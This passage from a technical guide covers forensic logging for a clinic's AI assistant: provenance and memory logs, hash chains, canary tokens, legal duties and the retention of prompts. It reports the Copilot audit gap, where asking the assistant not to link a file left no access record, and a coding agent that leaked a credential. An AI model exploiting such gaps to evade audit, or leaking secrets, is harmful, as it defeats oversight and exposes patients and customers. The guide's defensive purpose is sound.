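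None of these copyright rulings decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich reasoning weakens the claim that a model can't contain a text because no particular weight holds it. That reasoning fits the clinic's findings better where the model reproduces the data, as it did the lyrics. An example is a phone number that comes out within 100,000 tries and scores well above controls. The reasoning fits less well where an attacker can only confirm a message they already have, because the model never reproduces the text.

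### What each position means for a stolen adapter

If the thief had taken only the adapter, then on the Hamburg view the stolen file would contain no personal data, and its theft would not by itself trigger Article 33. Any phone number the thief got the model to produce would be personal data, but the clinic might never learn of it. The Hamburg argument is also weakest for an adapter like this one, which the clinic trained only on its own patients' messages and which measurably reproduces some of their phone numbers.

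In the EDPB's view, the clinic would have to show that extraction is insignificant. It could hardly do so, because its own tests recovered 30 phone numbers and confirmed 1,760 messages. It should therefore treat the theft as a breach involving all 10,000 messages and notify the authority. Whether it must also tell the patients depends on whether the risk to them is high. If the clinic treats a stigmatized condition, the ability to confirm that someone is a patient may be enough to make the risk high.

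The clinic would have a better case for anonymity if it had run several attacks, shown that they work on a model known to leak, and found that they all failed on its own model. Training with differential privacy at a small $\varepsilon$ would strengthen the case further.

Article 33 requires an organization to document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't report. A clinic that relies on the Hamburg view as its reason not to report should record its reasoning and keep the adapter and its test results, because its own authority may apply the EDPB's test. The notes on 25 patients that were actually disclosed are personal data on either view, so the clinic probably has to notify the authority and those patients.

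## Which logs to keep so that a breach can be investigated

The clinic's flow logs recorded only how much data moved, so it can't identify any of the messages that left its index server. Its training manifest, however, lists all 10,000 messages used to train the stolen adapter. Whoever sets up the logs can base what they record on the questions an investigator will ask.

| Question | Record that answers it | What the investigator does without it |
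|---|---|---|
| Whose message does this vector represent? | The source of each chunk | Embeds every old message again and looks for a match |
| Whose data trained this adapter? | The training manifest | Runs membership tests, which may miss most of the records |
| What did the attacker's questions retrieve? | The identifiers of the returned chunks | Replays the questions and accepts some errors |
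| Who received a false note? | Every read of the agent's memory | Checks 600 sessions instead of 14 |
| Why did the assistant send that email? | The model version and the parts of the prompt | Guesses from the wording |
| Did a deleted message survive? | A list of its copies and how staff removed each one | Searches every disk and backup |
| Which files did the intruder open? | The operating system's file-access log | Reports 66 MB of unknown content |

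Teams that run AI systems already collect some of this, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that teams treat it as operational data when monitoring, not as evidence that someone may challenge. Monitoring tools often keep only a sample of requests, shorten long fields and delete entries after a few weeks, which is good enough for spotting a slow server. But if the clinic's tool kept one request in ten, the log would miss about 90% of the attacker's questions.

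### Data going in

A provenance log links each stored or generated item to the sources it came from. For the vector index, it starts with one record per chunk. This is what the clinic could have written for the lithium message (the dots stand for the rest of a 64-character hash):

```
time             2026-03-02 19:40:55 UTC
source           message 7714
source_hash      5d1e...
chunk            c-20931, characters 1 to 83
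embedding_model  embedder-a, release 3
index            messages, version 412
```

The source and chunk fields let an investigator identify the patients whose chunks were stolen. The clinic has to keep the link from message 7714 to its patient for as long as it keeps the log, even if it deletes the message, or it won't know whom to notify. The investigator needs the embedding model's release to know which inverter to build.

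The source hash shows which version of a text went into the index, but an ordinary hash of a short text is easy to undo by guessing. A phone number with seven unpredictable digits has 10 million possibilities, and a laptop can hash all of them in seconds. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so a thief can't test guesses without that key. The clinic should use keyed hashes for patient text and store the key separately from the logs.

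The training manifest needs one record per training run:

```
adapter_hash     e07b...
base_model       7 billion parameters, hash 31c9...
data             10,000 messages, list hash 8a44...
method           LoRA, inner dimension 16, dropout 0.1
passes           3
loss_on          patients' messages and staff replies
seed             71
code_version     a19f...
checkpoints      2, deleted 2026-04-20
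```

The list is a separate file with an identifier and a keyed hash for each message, and it takes 1 MB at about 100 bytes per message. The adapter's hash lets the investigator match the manifest to the file the intruder downloaded, if the storage system logs the hash of each download. The seed and settings let the clinic train the reference adapters that several of the earlier tests need. The loss_on field shows whether to run a membership test on the patients' words, the staff's replies or both.

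### Searches, notes and replies

A retrieval record should come from the search software itself and list what the search returned, whatever the assistant later wrote:

```
request          r-88213
time             2026-05-11 08:14:30 UTC
account          5521
question         encrypted copy q-88213
index            messages, version 419
settings         5 results, no filter
returned         c-20931, c-08814, c-31077, c-00452, c-17760
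in_prompt        all 5
```

If another model rewrites the question before the search, the log should include both wordings. An investigator who has to replay the question also needs to know the index version.

The log needs a record of each write to the agent's memory and each read from it. The first record below covers the assistant's note on the lithium patient, and the second covers a later session that used that note.

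```
event            write
entry            n-6120, version 1
writer           assistant, session s-30417
sources          messages 7714 and 7715

event            read
entry            n-6120, version 1
session          s-30988, account 6402
request          r-90127
route            added to the prompt automatically
```

The writer field distinguishes the assistant's notes from those written by a person or an outside tool. The investigator can use the sources to find the original conversation and check the note against it. The route field covers notes that the software adds to a prompt automatically, which a transcript may leave out.

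The generation record for the same request explains the email to the pharmacy:

```
request          r-90127
model            base 31c9..., adapter e07b..., 16-bit
settings         temperature 0.7, at most 400 tokens
prompt_parts     template 18, question q-90127, note n-6120 version 1
prompt_hash      c2f0...
tool_calls       t-551 send_email, pharmacy, accepted
reply            encrypted copy a-90127
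```

A text search would miss the link between the note and the email, but searching the logs for n-6120 finds request r-90127, which leads to the email.

An investigator can use a prompt hash to check a reconstructed prompt by joining the listed parts in order, hashing the result and comparing the hashes, but can't recover the prompt from the hash itself. This check works only if the clinic keeps the old versions of its templates and notes. If another company hosts the model, the clinic can log only the version name that company returns, which doesn't prove which version ran.

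None of these records would have shown the intruder copying the index files, because a copy command bypasses the search software. To record the copying, the operating system has to log which program and account opened each file. The database opens its own files all day, so the clinic should watch for any other program that opens them and send those entries to another machine at once. With such a log, the clinic might have learned whether the intruder read the whole index or a quarter of it.

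### Deletions

```
request          erasure 208
item             message 7714
copies           c-20931, n-6120, 3 summaries, 2 backups
method           index rebuilt as version 431, notes rewritten
check            disk search for the vector: 0 matches
control          same search on the old index: 1 match
outstanding      backup of April 1, expires 2026-07-01
```

The control line shows that the search can find the vector when it is present. The outstanding line stops the clinic from telling a patient that a message is gone while it is still in a backup. The record should contain no text from the message, but it still reveals that someone asked for erasure, so it needs the same protection as the other logs.

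### Daily storage for 50,000 requests

Suppose the clinic's assistant handles 50,000 requests a day, each with one search, four memory reads and one model call. The records for each request, including hashes and timestamps, take roughly 2,000 bytes. At four characters per token, an assembled prompt of 4,000 tokens adds about 16,000 bytes and a reply of 300 tokens adds about 1,200.

| What the clinic keeps | Per request | Per day | Over 183 days |
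|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers only | 2,000 bytes | 100 MB | 18 GB |
| Identifiers, plus the text of each question and reply | 3,500 bytes | 175 MB | 32 GB |
| Identifiers, plus every assembled prompt and reply | 19,200 bytes | 960 MB | 176 GB |

The middle row assumes a 300-byte question. That log allows nearly the same reconstruction as the one in the last row, because its identifiers point to templates, chunks and notes that the clinic stores once. Even the log in the last row fits on an ordinary disk, so storage cost is a weak reason to keep less.

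An agent that works through 20 steps sends its prompt to the model 20 times. At the same prompt length, logging every copy in full would take about 17 GB a day.

The clinic shouldn't log each question's embedding, even though doing so would make replays easier. At 6,144 bytes each, the embeddings would add 307 MB a day, and a thief could invert them just like the ones in the index.

### Making changes to the log visible

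An intruder with control of a server may edit its logs. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the new record, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256 and $\|$ means that the program joins the two pieces of data.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number of the retrieved message, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0.

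| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account 5521 retrieved message 417 | (31 × 0 + 417) mod 997 | 417 |
| 2 | Account 5521 retrieved message 902 | (31 × 417 + 902) mod 997 | 868 |
| 3 | Account 5521 retrieved message 655 | (31 × 868 + 655) mod 997 | 644 |

Suppose the intruder changes 902 to 118 to hide the second retrieval. The hash of entry 2 should now be 84, but the log still has 868. If the intruder corrects that hash too, the hash of entry 3 becomes 268 instead of 644. Removing entry 2 altogether would make the last hash 621. With this toy function, someone could easily adjust the third record until the result was 644 again, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

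An intruder who alters a log entry and recalculates every later hash leaves a consistent chain. The clinic can detect this only if it has saved a recent hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. If the log server sends its latest hash to a separate system every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour without detection. Deleting entries from the end also leaves a valid chain, so the clinic needs the saved hash to detect that too.

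A hash chain cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the intruder used a nurse's stolen password, the log preserves the nurse's account number. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged.

### The Copilot audit gap

The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, had a gap of this kind in 2025. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log recorded that Copilot had opened it for that user. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman, who was building a product that used Copilot's logs, reports finding on July 4 that the log didn't record the access if he asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit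 Records* (2025) explains that the event lacked the file's name.

This required no hacking skill and could happen by accident. Korman noticed it while testing ordinary features. He says Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that it would finish the fix on August 17. It didn't issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws, because customers had nothing to install. In a call on August 14, it told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. That decision matters more to investigators than the flaw itself, because a company looking into a leak from early 2025 might search its Copilot log, find no sign that an employee opened a file, and clear that employee without knowing that the log couldn't support that conclusion.

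After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or citing it, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. That was a single test of one kind of request. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to some settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, didn't produce the events described in Microsoft's documentation.

An organization should therefore test its logs before it needs them. The clinic can plant a harmless document and ask the assistant about it in several ways, such as requesting a summary without a link, requesting a translation, asking a yes-or-no question, and making a request that the assistant refuses. Each request should leave a record with the document's identifier. If the clinic repeats the test after every update, it can tell whether and when the log became unreliable.

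### Planted markers

Another way to detect theft is to plant canary tokens, which are fake files, links or passwords that no honest user would touch. A token sends an alert when someone uses it. Haroon Meer, whose company Thinkst runs a canary service, told Krebs on Security (2023) that it is "really hard" for an attacker who finds a key to a cloud environment not to try it once.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the industrial security company Dragos tested AI suppliers by putting canary tokens in about two million prompts. Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Each prompt had its own web links and credentials, including working Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys to empty accounts, so when someone used one, Dragos could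 tell which prompt had been read.

Attackers had stolen data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach went back to mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and with them a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours and used them to look for more credentials. Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled those alongside Dragos's bait requests.

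*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) also found that prompts could be read without a break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, sellers could turn on request logging and keep the prompts. At one Chinese AI lab, systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention.

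An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key, because a security scanner might plausibly open a link but not log in with someone's AWS key. The AI company MiniMax, for example, said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, saved them in its security logs and opened some automatically. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

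OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model hosts, describes how it acted on the study in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It dropped three hosts and removed the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It is also adapting the markers so it can run such checks continually.

Thieves can act much faster than in the Dragos study. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), hrbrmstr describes decoy servers that held fake AWS credentials in settings files. Over six days, a thief took 53 of the credentials and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. In one case the login came from a machine that had never contacted the decoys, so a thief may use a marker from a different address than the one they stole it from.

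The clinic's three stores need different markers:

| Where | Marker | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Index server's disk | A fake AWS key in a settings file | A careful intruder may leave it alone |
| Vector index | None that works well | A random link rarely survives inversion |
| Adapter's training data | A random code, recorded before training | It helps prove where a model came from but sends no alert |
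| Agent memory | A note on an invented patient, with an email address used nowhere else | Staff or the assistant may take the patient for real |

A unique link is as unpredictable as the hard passwords that an inverter rarely recovered in Seputis and Langerak's tests. If a copy of the adapter turns up elsewhere, the clinic can use the training code to run the planted-record test on that copy.

A marker that nobody uses is weak evidence that nobody stole the data. If an intruder copies a share $f$ of the records at random and has a chance $u$ of using any marker among them, the chance that at least one of $m$ markers raises an alert is

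$$1-(1-fu)^m.$$

Suppose the clinic plants ten invented patients in the notes and an intruder copies a quarter of the notes. The clinic would have a 94% chance of getting an alert if the intruder used every invented patient they copied, and a 40% chance if they used only one in five.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period.

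These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as certain medical devices. The clinic's assistant could fall into the first group if it decides which emergency patients to treat first, or into the second if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. An assistant that only answers questions and drafts replies may fall into neither.

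Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. A high-risk assistant could arguably comply without logging any chunk identifiers, so an organization that records only what the Act spells out may be unable to investigate a breach.

In the United States, HIPAA's security rule requires clinics to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. The rule doesn't mention embeddings or prompts, but it covers systems where they contain that information.

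### Standards for the fields

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the data that software reports about itself, so that different tools can read it. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the model a program requested, the model that produced the reply, the number of tokens, the conversation and each tool call. Tools that follow the conventions should record the text of prompts and replies only if someone turns that option on. At the start of 2026, the project still marked these conventions as in development, so names could change. The clinic could adopt them for its generation records but would have to add its own fields for the adapter's hash and the index version.

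The international management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and calls for event logs at least while a system is in use, but it doesn't specify the fields. In 2025, a more specific standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the stage where national bodies vote on a draft. An organization that wants to build to it should check which version is current.

Standard names help most when an investigator has to combine logs from several companies. They don't make monitoring data usable as evidence if the tool dropped the relevant records through sampling or an intruder could edit them.

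### The case against keeping prompts

A log of full prompts puts the text that the clinic is trying to protect in one place. Several companies found this out in 2026, including Together AI, whose *Security event* (2026) notified customers about leaked prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of customers' requests for testing and kept them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

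Logs can also contain secrets by accident. The *Security Incident Report* (2026) from the hosting company NEAR AI describes an intruder who took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. The logs exposed access keys belonging to two customers.

Microsoft's general audit log for Copilot leaves out the text of prompts and replies because an attacker who took over an administrator's account could otherwise harvest sensitive data from it, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Microsoft keeps the conversations in separate compliance records, which Office 365 for IT Pros retrieved from a user's mailbox. The same article cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that detailed records can widen a lawsuit, because the other side may demand every file that Copilot consulted.

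Logging full conversations may also violate the GDPR's principle of data minimization, which limits personal data to what its purpose requires. Investigating breaches is a legitimate purpose, but it would be hard to show that it requires keeping six months of patients' full conversations when investigators can answer most of their questions from identifiers.

Keeping only identifiers largely answers both objections. But the clinic needed the saved replies to narrow the 60 patients whose notes entered the attacker's prompts to the 25 whose notes the assistant disclosed. Identifiers are also not fully anonymous, since a thief who has the table linking messages to patients can see whose records each account retrieved.

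The clinic can keep replies at less risk if the logging server encrypts them with a public key, which can't decrypt them, and the private key stays on a system that the assistant never uses. An intruder on the logging server then couldn't read the years of text stored there. They could still see new requests before encryption, as NEAR AI's intruder could have done on a server that was processing users' requests.

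Keeping conversation text for a shorter time leaves less for an intruder to steal. At 50,000 requests a day, a 30-day store holds the text of 1.5 million requests and a six-month store about 9 million. But an intrusion can go unnoticed for longer than 30 days. With 30-day retention, a provider that learned in November of a theft in mid-July would already have deleted the text from July through September.

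The best compromise is to keep identifiers for a long time and text for a short time. The clinic can encrypt each day's questions and replies with a new key and destroy the key after 30 days, which makes every copy unreadable, including backups. If the hash chain covers the encrypted text, destroying a key doesn't break it. The clinic also needs a way to stop destroying keys as soon as it suspects a breach, and at least one person other than the system's administrator should have to approve any decryption.

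### A minimum set and a fuller set

The minimum set below contains no patient text and fits within the 100 MB a day for identifiers, apart from the server logs. The clinic should keep it for at least a year if the law allows. The fuller set adds the text, which is kept for 30 days. If the clinic has to build the logs in stages, it should start with file access, returned chunks and memory reads, because nobody can reliably reconstruct those afterwards. A missing manifest is often easier to rebuild if the training folder survives.

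| Record | Minimum set | The fuller set adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Message and chunk identifiers, embedding model and release | Keyed hash of the text, index version |
| Training | List of messages, base model, settings, seed, adapter hash | Hash of the list, code version, checkpoints, a planted code |
| Retrieval | Time, account, chunks returned, chunks that reached the prompt | Encrypted question, search settings, copies of the index at set dates |
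| Memory | Writer, sources and every read | Every earlier version of each entry |
| Generation | Model and adapter hashes, tool calls and their recipients | Prompt parts and hash, encrypted reply |
| Deletion | Item, known copies, method and date | Disk search with its control, outstanding backups |
| Servers | File access, downloads and outgoing traffic, stored on another machine | Hash chain with an hourly copy of the latest hash elsewhere, planted keys |
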